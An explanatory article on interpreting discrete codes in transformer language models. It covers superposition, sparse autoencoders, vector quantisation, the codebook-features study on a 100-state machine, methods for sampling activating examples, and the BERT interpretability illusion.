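# Automated interpretation of discrete codes in transformer models

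## What is a discrete code, and what does it mean to interpret one?

A discrete code is one item from a finite, learned list that researchers use to describe a neural network's internal activity. The activity itself consists of long vectors of real numbers, which are hard to interpret directly. With a list of codes, researchers can describe the activity at a given word by naming the active items, such as 412 and 9,077. They build these lists with sparse autoencoders or vector quantisation. Interpreting a code means explaining in ordinary words what it stands for and checking that explanation against the network's behaviour.

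### Activations and the residual stream

Transformers are the architecture behind current language models. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that works on each token's vector separately. At the end, an unembedding step converts the last vector into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

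*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description of transformers that later interpretability work adopted. Each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Each block takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it, which is how earlier layers pass results to later ones. *Talking Heads* traces specific cases in which earlier layers write to small subspaces of the stream and later layers read from them.

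An activation vector (or activation) is the list of numbers at one place in the network for one token. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives its length as 2,048 for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 28 layers, and 5,120 for the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. Even the small model therefore produces 57,344 numbers per token in the residual stream across its layers.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

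A neuron is one unit of an MLP's hidden layer and contributes one number to the activation. Interpreting an MLP one neuron at a time is the obvious approach and sometimes works, but neurons are often polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Interpreting the residual stream one coordinate at a time is even less promising. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, see little reason to expect individual coordinates to correspond to anything meaningful.

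The leading explanation is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction that spans many neurons. A space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* directions at right angles to one another, so the extra directions must overlap.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. Red, green and blue are arrows of length 1, set 120 degrees apart, and the amount of red in a point is measured by its dot product with the red arrow. A purely red point scores 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the other colours. A rectifier (ReLU) removes both errors by replacing negative numbers with zero. But when red and green are both present, they score only 0.5 each, half the true amount. Superposition therefore works well only when features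 are sparse, meaning that few of them occur at the same time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained small networks to fit five features into two dimensions, varying the sparsity of the features between runs, and found that superposition emerged when features were sparse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) infers that rare features are the most likely to share space, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions of their own.

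Polysemanticity can arise without superposition, as an example from Bricken and colleagues shows. In the example, four contexts occur equally often, each followed by a different token, and the model has a single on-or-off neuron. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts perfectly there and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two of the four contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

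Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features for tracing which parts of a model produce a given behaviour. This weakens the case against neurons as the unit of interpretation, but the result concerns how few units a tracing needs, not whether one short phrase can describe each unit.

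### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a large pool. For an activation *x* of length *n*, an encoder computes *m* coefficients, with *m* usually many times larger than *n*, and a decoder adds up *m* directions weighted by those coefficients:

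f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + d

Here E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices, b and d are learned offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each of the *m* units is a sparse feature. Its coefficient is zero on most tokens and positive on the others, and its column of D is its direction in activation space. (The literature uses "feature" both for these units and for the properties that a network is supposed to represent. Whether the two coincide is an open question, so the adjective is worth keeping.) In the basic version, training minimises

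‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second, λ times the sum of the coefficients, penalises heavy use of the features. Cunningham and colleagues hold every direction at length 1. Otherwise training could shrink the penalty for free, by making the coefficients smaller and the directions longer.

For example, suppose activations have two dimensions and there are three sparse features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The encoder uses the same directions with zero offsets. For the activation (3, 1), the dot products are 3, 1 and −3, and the rectifier turns them into coefficients of 3, 1 and 0. The decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), which is exactly the original activation.

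Training may not produce a perfect reconstruction. With λ = 2, the perfect reconstruction has a penalty of 2 × 4 = 8 and no error, so its total loss is 8. Lowering each encoder offset to −1 changes the coefficients to 2, 0 and 0. The reconstruction becomes (2, 0), with a squared error of 2, but the penalty falls to 4 and the total loss to 6. Training therefore favors the sparser code, even though it distorts the activation by omitting the weak second feature and giving the first a coefficient of 2 instead of 3.

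Later designs avoid the second distortion. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a JumpReLU, which keeps coefficients above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Its loss counts the active features instead of summing their strengths. *Qwen-Scope* uses a top-k rule, which keeps the 50 or 100 largest coefficients and discards the rest. In the two-dimensional example, a threshold of 2 or a top-k rule with k = 1 would give 3, 0 and 0.

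Real SAEs also lose information. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured released SAEs on Wikipedia text. One of them, with 16K features for layer 6 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, had about 38 features active per token and left 22.6% of the variance in the activations unexplained. A related SAE with about 76 active features left 18.6% unexplained. Even perfect descriptions of these codes would not cover the roughly one fifth of the variance that the codes miss.

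Researchers began using SAEs on language models in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues trained them mainly on the residual streams of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of up to 131,072 features and closely studied a dictionary of 4,096. Templeton and colleagues (2024), also at Anthropic, then scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and steered its output with some of the features they found.

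### Vector quantisation

Vector quantisation is the blunter instrument. It keeps a codebook of K vectors, e₁ to e_K, and replaces an incoming vector *z* with whichever of them lies nearest:

k = argminⱼ ‖z − eⱼ‖

If a codebook contains the three quantised codes (4, 0), (0, 4) and (−2, 2), their squared distances from the same activation, (3, 1), are 2, 18 and 26. The rule selects the first code because it is closest, so everything downstream receives (4, 0) instead of (3, 1).

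van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, built this step into a trainable network, the vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE). An encoder produces *z*, the codebook replaces it, and a decoder rebuilds the original data from the replacement. Their data were images, video and speech. In one experiment they reduced a 128 × 128 colour picture to a 32 × 32 grid in which each cell held one of 512 codes.

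The selection step makes the encoder hard to train because a small change in *z* usually leaves the selected code unchanged. The gradient through the selection is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the encoder would learn nothing. The straight-through estimator avoids this by copying the gradient at the quantised vector directly to *z* on the backward pass, as if quantisation had changed nothing. If raising the second coordinate of the quantised vector (4, 0) would help the decoder, the encoder gets an update that raises the second coordinate of *z* = (3, 1).

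This shortcut bypasses the codebook, so the codes need a loss of their own. The full objective has three terms:

−log p(data | e) + ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β‖z − sg[e]‖²

The symbol sg marks a stop-gradient, which treats the expression inside the brackets as a constant. (Van den Oord and colleagues print the first term without its minus sign; *Hierarchical Autoregressive Image Models with Auxiliary Decoders* (2019) includes it.) The second term, the codebook loss, pulls the selected code towards the encoder's output. The third, the commitment loss, pulls the output towards the code. Without it, the outputs could grow without limit if the encoder trained faster than the codebook. In the example, both squared distances equal 2. With β = 0.25, the value used in the original experiments, one gradient step on these two terms with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the code from (4, 0) to (3.8, 0.2) and the encoder's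 output from (3, 1) to (3.05, 0.95).

Some implementations skip the codebook loss and instead set each code to a running average of the vectors assigned to it (*Generative Models*, 2026). This makes a quantised code easy to understand as the mean of the activations it replaces. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) brought codebooks inside transformer language models and allowed several codes to be on at once, with their vectors added together.

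### Graded codes and on-or-off codes

Both methods produce a finite list, but only the quantised codes are fully discrete. Sparse features form a discrete set, and each feature has a continuous strength. The first feature in the example had a strength of 3, and on another token it might have a strength of 0.3 or 11. A quantised code is either on or off, so it doesn't record how strong the match was. A choice of one code from a codebook of 512 carries at most 9 bits.

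A description of a sparse feature has to hold over a range of strengths, and it may fit the top of the range better than the bottom. Cunningham and colleagues show a sparse feature that responds mostly to apostrophes. At high strengths the tokens are nearly all apostrophes, while at low strengths they include other punctuation. Someone who looked only at the strongest activations would write "apostrophes", which is accurate only for those activations. It is hard to tell by looking whether the weak activations matter. Tamkin and colleagues cite an earlier speculation that low neuron activations can "smuggle" important information between layers even when the high ones look perfectly interpretable. A quantised code has no low activations that could carry such information, and a reader can draw examples from all its occurrences without choosing a cutoff.

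This simplicity loses information. The vectors (3, 1) and (5, −1) are both at squared distance 2 from (4, 0), so the codebook maps them to the same code, even though their second coordinates have opposite signs. The SAE distinguishes them, with coefficients of 3, 1, 0 for the first and 5, 0, 0 for the second. A quantised code represents a region of activation space, and the vectors in that region may not share a meaning even though the code is either on or off.

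### Retrieve, propose, test

Bricken and colleagues set out criteria for a useful decomposition. One should be able to state the conditions under which each feature is active (an input-side description) and its effects on later layers (an output-side description). The input-side description should make sense on varied data, and the two descriptions should agree. Together, the features should also account for a significant share of what the layer does. Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic about whether a model is really composed of such features or whether the features are only a convenient way to describe it afterwards, but they take the recurrence of similar features across models as a sign of some independent existence.

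In practice, interpreting a code takes three steps. First, researchers run the model over a large body of text and collect a sample of the passages where the code is active, called activating examples. Next, a person or a language model (the explainer) proposes a description of what the examples share. In an illustration from Tamkin and colleagues, a code that is active mainly around "candle", "matches" and "lighters" probably has something to do with fire. Finally, researchers test the description by prediction or by intervention. In a prediction test, a language model called the scorer uses the description to predict where the code will be active in other text. In an intervention, researchers change the code's value while the model is running and check whether the output changes as the description implies.

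The apostrophe feature shows how the steps fit together. The description "apostrophes" came from the retrieved tokens. Cunningham and colleagues then subtracted the feature from the residual stream, which reduced the logit for "s" the most. This was consistent with the description, since "s" follows the apostrophe in "let's" and in possessives. But the description was still too broad, because the feature does not activate on all apostrophes. The same dictionary contains other features for apostrophes in different contexts, such as "I'll" and "don't".

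A careful person can do all this for a few dozen codes, but the open collections are far larger. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, according to VentureBeat's *DeepMind's Gemma Scope peers under the hood of large language models*. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers every layer of every Gemma 3 model from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Similar collections exist for Llama 3.1 8B (Llama Scope) and seven Qwen models (*Qwen-Scope*). For Qwen3-8B alone, *Qwen-Scope* has 64K features at each of 36 layers, or about 2.3 million at a single sparsity setting. At five minutes each, describing them would take a person about 190,000 hours, or nearly a century of full-time work. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of generating descriptions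 with an open language model at $200 per million features.

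## What does a complete interpretation look like when the true states are known?

Descriptions are easy to generate but hard to check, because nobody has a list of what a language model represents. Tamkin and colleagues avoided this problem by training a small transformer on sequences from a machine they had built. They knew every state the machine could be in, so they could compare each code with the state it seemed to stand for. They could also swap one code for another and check whether the model's predictions changed to match. Their paper, *Codebook Features*, then applies the same steps to real text, where the true states are unknown. It came out in October 2023 and appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

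### A codebook inside the network

A codebook layer takes an activation *a* and computes its cosine similarity to every code in the codebook:

sim(a, cᵢ) = a · cᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖cᵢ‖)

This measures the angle between the two vectors, regardless of their lengths. The layer then replaces *a* with the sum of the *k* most similar codes.

With the codes (4, 0), (0, 4) and (−2, 2) from the earlier example, the activation (3, 1) has similarities of 0.95, 0.32 and −0.45. The layer outputs (4, 0) for k = 1 and (4, 4) for k = 2. The second output is further from the activation, with a squared distance of 10 compared with 2 for the first. A sparse autoencoder could have given the second direction a small coefficient, but a codebook can't, so training has to find codes whose unweighted sums are useful.

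Tamkin and colleagues put these layers in two places. Each attention head can have its own codebook just before the head's projection into the residual stream, and an MLP block can have one just before its output joins the stream. The residual stream itself stays continuous.

The layers discard a lot of information. A choice of *k* codes from 10,000 carries at most log₂ of the number of possible choices, which is 14 bits for one code, 91 for eight and 804 for a hundred. A vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each holds 16,384 bits, so Tamkin and colleagues describe a reduction by a factor of more than 100. This overstates the reduction in their largest model, where each layer has 16 attention heads, each with its own codebook and an output of only 64 numbers, or 1,024 bits. With eight codes per head, 1,024 bits become at most 91, a reduction by a factor of about 11.

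### Training the network to live with its codes

Training starts from an existing model and fine-tunes it with the codebooks in place. The loss has two parts:

L = L_LM + λ · MSE(C(a), sg[a])

L_LM is the usual next-token loss, C(a) is the codebook's output, and MSE is the mean squared error between that output and the activation. Tamkin and colleagues set λ to 1. Cosine similarity ignores length, so without the MSE term the codes could grow until training became unstable. The stop-gradient, sg, ensures that this term updates only the codes. Letting it update the network as well damaged the model's abilities. As in a VQ-VAE, a straight-through estimator passes gradients through the selection step. Only the selected codes receive gradients.

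The network has to change along with the codes. In the largest model, Tamkin and colleagues got a next-token accuracy of about 46% by fine-tuning the network and codebooks together. When they froze the network and trained the codebooks on reconstruction alone, accuracy fell to 28%. The codes therefore describe the fine-tuned network rather than the original.

### A machine with 100 states

The test data, called TokFSM, come from a finite-state machine, which moves between a fixed set of states. This one has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state has 10 successors, picked at random when the machine was built, and the machine moves to each with probability 0.1. The training sequences are runs of the machine with every digit as a separate token. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab, the run 42, 95, 12 becomes 4, 2, 9, 5, 1, 2.

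Splitting the states into digits gives the task some of the structure of language. A 2 could be the end of 42 or the start of 27, so the model has to combine tokens into states, determine which states can follow, and output the next state one digit at a time.

Tamkin and colleagues trained 4-layer transformers with 128 neurons per MLP layer and compared several codebook settings:

| Codebooks on | Active codes (k) | Codebook size | Loss | Valid transitions |
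|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 1.179 | 96.77% |
| Attention | 1 | 2,000 | 1.180 | 96.39% |
| Attention and MLP | 1 | 10,000 | 1.269 | 63.65% |
| Attention and MLP | 4 | 2,000 | 1.204 | 76.32% |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 20,000 | 1.183 | 91.53% |
| Attention and MLP | 128 | 20,000 | 1.178 | 95.82% |

The last column gives the share of moves in the model's generated sequences that the machine could make. The losses look high only because the machine is random. Even a perfect model could only narrow the next state down to ten possibilities, which leaves a loss of ln 10, or 2.30, per state and 1.15 per token. The model without codebooks had learned nearly everything it could.

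Tamkin and colleagues chose to analyze the model with 10,000 codes per codebook and k = 1 at both attention and MLP layers. It is the easiest model to interpret because exactly one code is active in each codebook at each token. It gives the cleanest interpretation in the paper, but it also performs worst in the table, with more than a third of its moves impossible. Random guessing would produce a valid move 10% of the time, so the model had still clearly learned much of the machine.

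### Matching codes to states

The researchers first looked at the tokens on which each code was active. In the last three MLP layers, they found what they call state codes, which are active on the second digit of a particular state. For instance, code 2543 in MLP layer 2 is active on the 0 of state 40, but not on the 0s of states 80, 70 and 50 in the same sequence.

They also found state-plus-digit codes, which are active on a particular digit when it follows a particular state. The machine allows 686 such combinations. These codes are the better evidence against superposition, because a layer of 128 neurons could in principle have a separate neuron for each of the 100 states, but not for each of the 686 combinations.

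To test the state codes, Tamkin and colleagues treated each one as a classifier that predicts the machine is in a particular state whenever the code is on. Precision is the share of the code's activations for which this prediction is correct, and recall is the share of the state's occurrences for which the code is on. A neuron's activity is graded, so it needs a threshold to serve as a classifier. For each state, they set the neurons' thresholds to match the code's recall and chose the neuron with the highest precision. The codes had an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the chosen neurons.

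Several states often share one code, according to the appendix to the paper, although Stanford AI Lab describes the model as giving almost every state a separate code. Sharing becomes more common in the higher layers. By the end of training, MLP layer 1 used 1,027 of its 10,000 codes, while layer 3, the last, used only 247, too few for every combination of state and digit to have its own. States that share a code tend to have similar next-token distributions. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the network moves from identifying the state to forming its prediction, so differences that don't affect the prediction can disappear. If so, "state 40" would be too narrow a description for some last-layer codes, and a better one would group states by what can follow them.

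Other codes remained unexplained even though the true states were known. Some were active with no discernible pattern. Some attention codes responded to every state with the same first digit, such as 51, 52 and 53, although these states are unrelated in the machine. Such a code might be an intermediate step in computing the state, or a leftover of training that has no function.

### Swapping one state for another

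A code that is active in state 40 might not affect the model's predictions. The researchers tested this by swapping codes. Suppose the model has just read the 0 of state 40. The researchers replace the active code in an MLP codebook with one that belongs to another state, such as 17, and let the model recompute everything from that point. If the codes represent states, the model should now predict a successor of 17.

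They measured the result with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a distance between two probability distributions P and Q:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of P ln(P/M) over all possible next tokens. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical. Tamkin and colleagues scaled it so that the distance before any swap equals 1.

For example, suppose the successors of state 40 begin equally often with 1 or 2, and those of state 17 equally often with 2 or 3. Over the digits 1, 2 and 3, the two distributions are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), and their divergence is 0.347. If the model predicts (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) after the swap, its divergence from the state-17 distribution is 0.037. The scaled score is 0.037/0.347, or about 0.11, so the swap removed 89% of the divergence.

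On average over 500 random state transitions, swapping the state codes in the MLP layers shifted the predictions almost entirely to the new state. Swapping state-plus-digit codes produced a distribution nearly identical to the new state's. This is much stronger evidence than a change in output alone, because almost any interference with a network changes its output, but random damage would be unlikely to produce the successors of one chosen state.

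The swap had to cover several layers to work. Changing the code in a single MLP layer, or the codes in all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect. Tamkin and colleagues conclude that the state information is spread across several MLP layers. Someone who swapped only one code and saw little effect could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the code was unrelated to the state.

### The same steps on real text

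In 2023 the researchers also applied the method to two language models that were small for the time. One was a 1-layer model with 21 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories. The other was the 24-layer Pythia-410M, which they fine-tuned on WikiText-103, a dataset of Wikipedia articles. For the main analysis they used codebooks only on the attention heads, with k = 8.

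Tamkin and colleagues read through activating examples and found codes for months after a preposition, names starting with B, years in the 2000s, square units and negative emotions. One TinyStories code was related to fighting, but it could be active on "the" and not on the word "quarrel" next to it. They suspect that the network stores information at nearby tokens and retrieves it later through attention. A person who looked only at the active word would have described this code as "the", and would have needed the surrounding sentence to describe it more accurately.

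Without a list of true states to check the codes against, the researchers picked codes with simple patterns in the larger model and wrote a regular expression, a text-matching rule, for each. The rule for years beginning with 2, for example, matched a 2 followed by three digits. They then repeated the comparison with neurons at matched recall. The codes' average precision was more than 30% higher than that of the best neurons.

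This result is weaker than the one on the state machine. The rules were imperfect; the one for countries, for example, missed some countries and spellings. The researchers also wrote the rules for codes that already looked interpretable, which they acknowledge favours the codes. Searching every neuron in the network for the best match offsets some of that bias, but because the comparison covers only those codes, it can't show how common they are.

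### Steering with topic codes

For the intervention on real text, Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that track a passage's topic. They first selected codes that were active on more than half the tokens in at least one sequence. A person then read the activating examples and kept the codes that seemed to follow a single topic. During generation, the researchers switched these codes on at every token, in both the prompt and the new text.

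They did this in two ways. In the milder one, the topic code replaced the least similar of the eight active codes in its codebook. In the stronger one, eight copies of the topic code replaced all eight. The layer sums its codes, so the head then outputs eight times the topic code and nothing else. It could never do this in normal use, because the eight selected codes are always different. A simple word search determined whether each text mentioned the topic:

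| Model | Topic | No steering | One code per codebook | All codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | Fire | 2.5% | 100% | – |
| TinyStories | Flower | 0% | 90% | – |
| TinyStories | Dragon | 2.5% | 65% | – |
| WikiText-103 | Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95% |
| WikiText-103 | Video game | 2.5% | 55% | 75% |
| WikiText-103 | Movie | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90% |
| WikiText-103 | Song | 20% | 32.5% | 85% |

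The larger model usually needed the stronger intervention. Every percentage in the results is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests 40 texts per condition. If so, the milder intervention raised the count for movies from 11 texts to 17, which could easily be chance. Chance is very unlikely to explain the rise for fire, from 1 text to 40.

The word search is also a lenient test. The rule for fire looks for the letters "fire", and one of the published fire stories is about a boy who feels like "a real fireman". The rule for football accepts "player" and "league". Many of the steered stories are incoherent, although the topic usually enters grammatically and often only at a suitable point in the story. In the conference version of the paper, Tamkin and colleagues also report steering the gender of pronouns.

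The results support a claim about groups of codes, since the fire result came from switching on 16 codes together and the milder football result from 18. Any single code might contribute little. In the state machine, the researchers could specify which predictions a swap should produce, but for a topic they could only expect a certain word to appear somewhere in the output.

### What the readability cost

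On Wikipedia text, the analysed 410M model had a loss of 2.74, against 2.41 for the same model fine-tuned without codebooks. A 160M model fine-tuned on the same articles reached 2.72. By this measure, adding the codebooks hurt the model about as much as cutting it to well under half its size. Tamkin and colleagues report that next-token accuracy usually drops by less than 5%. Here it fell from 50.5% to 46.7%, a drop of 3.8 percentage points but 7.6% of the original figure. Raising k to 64 recovered some of the lost performance but left many more active codes to read at each token.

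Generation also slowed from 14.8 to 4.6 tokens per second in a test on a 410M model, or to 7.2 with a fast search library to find the most similar codes. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) object to this slowdown and to the changed architecture, which makes the models harder to use with existing software. They also criticise the evidence for interpretability as mainly qualitative. This criticism is fair for the language models, where most of the evidence is lists of examples, but less so for the state machine.

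People could also understand a smaller fraction of the codes in larger models. Most codes in single-layer models had a comprehensible interpretation, but many in larger models did not. Stanford AI Lab leaves open whether more human effort would explain those codes or whether the training itself has to improve.

People did all the interpreting. They read the examples, proposed the roles, wrote the matching rules and filtered the topic codes. No language model wrote a description, and no scorer tested one on new text. Tamkin and colleagues mention automated interpretation only as something discrete codes might make easier.

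### Whether anyone scaled it up

No one seems to have scaled the design up much since. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models built to be readable, still lists the design's behaviour at larger scales as an open question. Ferrao and colleagues adopted the idea of forcing a network to select a few active parts, but they switch the selection off after training, and their models have only 3.6 million parameters. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses a codebook to find concepts across the layers of models such as RoBERTa, a text encoder from 2019.

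*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B from the company Guide Labs. Its readable parts are also built in during training. It has a single bottleneck just before the output step, whereas Tamkin and colleagues put codebooks at every layer. Its concepts come from a library of more than 33,000 that Guide Labs extracted from documents and named in advance, so nobody has to guess the meanings of these concepts from examples.

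The company reports from its own measurements that the penalty from this bottleneck stays small and fixed as models grow, and that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute. The instruction-tuned version does less well, averaging 33.6 on six benchmarks, compared with 27.9 for Llama 2 7B and 55.4 for Llama 3 8B. Steerling-8B also learned a second set of concepts without labels, and interpreting them still has to start with collecting examples.

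## How are the examples that activate a code found and chosen?

An explainer can describe only the examples it is given, usually a few dozen short passages drawn from thousands of activations. Its description can therefore change with the text researchers search, how they cut that text into passages, and the rule they use to pick among them.

### Scanning a corpus

For a sparse feature, the search runs as follows:

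1. Split a large body of text into sequences of fixed length and run each one through the model.
2. Pass every token's activation through the SAE, and store the position and strength of each feature that isn't zero.
3. Group these records by feature and set aside features with too few.
4. Pick some of each remaining feature's records and cut out a short passage around each active token.
5. Collect some passages in which the feature is inactive, for comparison.

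Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public corpus of training text, through their models in sequences of 256 tokens. For each feature, they showed the explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens each. One of their SAE collections has 131k features at each layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, of which about 43 are active on an average token. This gives about 430 million activations per layer, or about 3,300 per feature on average, so the 40 passages cover roughly 1% of an average feature's activations.

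Researchers cut the passages in different ways. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, kept ten tokens on each side of the active one, while *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* kept up to 32 tokens before it and none after. These language models read from left to right, so later tokens can't have caused the activation. But they can still help a reader. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that is active where the next words are likely to concern reputation, and a passage that stops at the active token would leave those words out. (Always centring the passage has a drawback too, because the position alone can then reveal the active token.)

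### Strongest, random or stratified

Suppose a feature has 3,000 recorded activations and the explainer will see 40. The simplest rule takes the 40 strongest, which all come from the top 1.3%. Random sampling gives every activation the same chance of being chosen. Stratified sampling sorts the activations by strength, divides them into ten groups of 300 (deciles) and takes four from each. Random sampling also takes four per decile on average, so it should give similar results to stratified sampling. Of the three rules, only random sampling works for quantised codes, because they have no strengths to sort by.

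Paulo and colleagues compared the three rules on the 131k-feature SAEs. They tested each description on 100 activating passages, ten per decile, and 100 inactive ones. The table gives median scores for fuzzing (judging marked tokens), detection (judging whole passages) and a cheaper test based on text similarity:

| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
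| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Stratified | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (random description) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The differences in score between the rules are small compared with the spread between features; the middle half of the stratified fuzzing scores runs from 0.69 to 0.87. The rules differ more in the kind of mistake they lead to. Descriptions written from the strongest examples were better at rejecting inactive passages but missed more weak activations.

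An explanation based only on the strongest examples can miss part of what activates a feature. Given only the strongest examples for one feature, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given examples sampled from all activation strengths, it also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. Fuzzing accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.95 and detection accuracy from 0.74 to 0.93, so the feature seems to respond to the string of letters at least as much as to the concept.

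For a second feature, the strongest examples instead led to the better description. It was about food, often leftovers, and scored 0.89 in both fuzzing and detection. The broader sample led to a vague description about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 in fuzzing and 0.54 in detection, barely above chance. The weaker examples in that sample had apparently hidden a pattern that was clear in the strongest ones.

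The test favours broad sampling because it gives every decile equal weight. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test on only the strongest activations would have hidden the weakness of the first rule. But a feature contributes more to the reconstruction when it activates more strongly, so a description that fits only the top decile may still cover much of what the feature adds.

Many researchers combine the strongest examples with others sampled from across the activation range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the range. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), human raters saw the top 20 and a random selection from lower ranges. Others use a single rule. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) used only the ten strongest sentences. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*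 (2026), an earlier tool called N2G took up to 16 activations at random. These differences make scores from different studies hard to compare.

### Codes with few examples or none

The average of 3,300 activations per feature hides a very uneven distribution. Paulo and colleagues report these shares per layer for Gemma 2 9B:

| SAE size | Corpus | Sequence length | Active at most about 200 times | Never active |
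|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131k | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | 30% | 15% |
| 131k | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 | – | 5% |
| 131k | The Pile | 256 | 15% | 1% |
| 16k | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | about 10% | – |

In the first row, nearly 20,000 features per layer have no examples, so this method can't describe them. Most of them are not dead, since many activate when the sequences are as long as those used to train the SAE, and nearly all activate on the Pile, a text collection closer to the SAE's training data. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE learned more features specific to its training data than the 16k SAE did.

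For the features that do activate, the choice between these two corpora matters little. The median detection score was 0.74 on RedPajama-v2 and 0.76 on the Pile.

A larger corpus also helps, but rare features require a much larger one. Paulo and colleagues used 40 activating passages to describe each feature and 100 to test the description. A feature active once per million tokens would yield about ten passages in their corpus, and they would need about 140 million tokens to collect 140.

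Researchers usually leave out rare features. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* aimed for 250 sufficiently active features per model, which required randomly drawing 300 features for Pythia-160M but 2,000 for the larger Apertus-8B. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* excluded features that were never active in 100,000 inputs before calculating the percentage that people could interpret. Such percentages cover only the features that are active often enough to study, which can be a small part of the SAE.

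### The interpretability illusion

Even a large set of examples can mislead readers about what a code represents if the examples all come from one kind of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this in BERT, a text encoder from Google. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model and recorded one vector of 768 numbers per sentence from the final layer. For each neuron (here, one of the 768 coordinates), they read the ten sentences in each dataset with the highest values.

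Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they showed characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each dataset alone would have suggested a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the lists of ten sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of lists of random sentences. But the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets, and lists for random directions in the vector space showed patterns just as often as those for neurons (82%). A clear pattern in the top ten is therefore poor evidence that the model uses that direction for anything.

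Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of the space. Sentences with similar content lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. Suppose, in two dimensions, that one dataset has song questions at (4, 1) and arithmetic questions at (1, 2), while another has dated events at (1, 4) and village statistics at (2, 1). The dot products with the direction (1, 1) are 5 and 3 in each dataset. Song questions therefore score highest in the first and dated events in the second, although the direction represents neither. The annotators also contributed to the illusion. They varied widely in how many patterns they found, which suggests that some of the patterns were imagined.

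The researchers also found some directions with a consistent meaning. They checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation. This held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, and for 1.9% across all four datasets. They advise testing an interpretation on several datasets.

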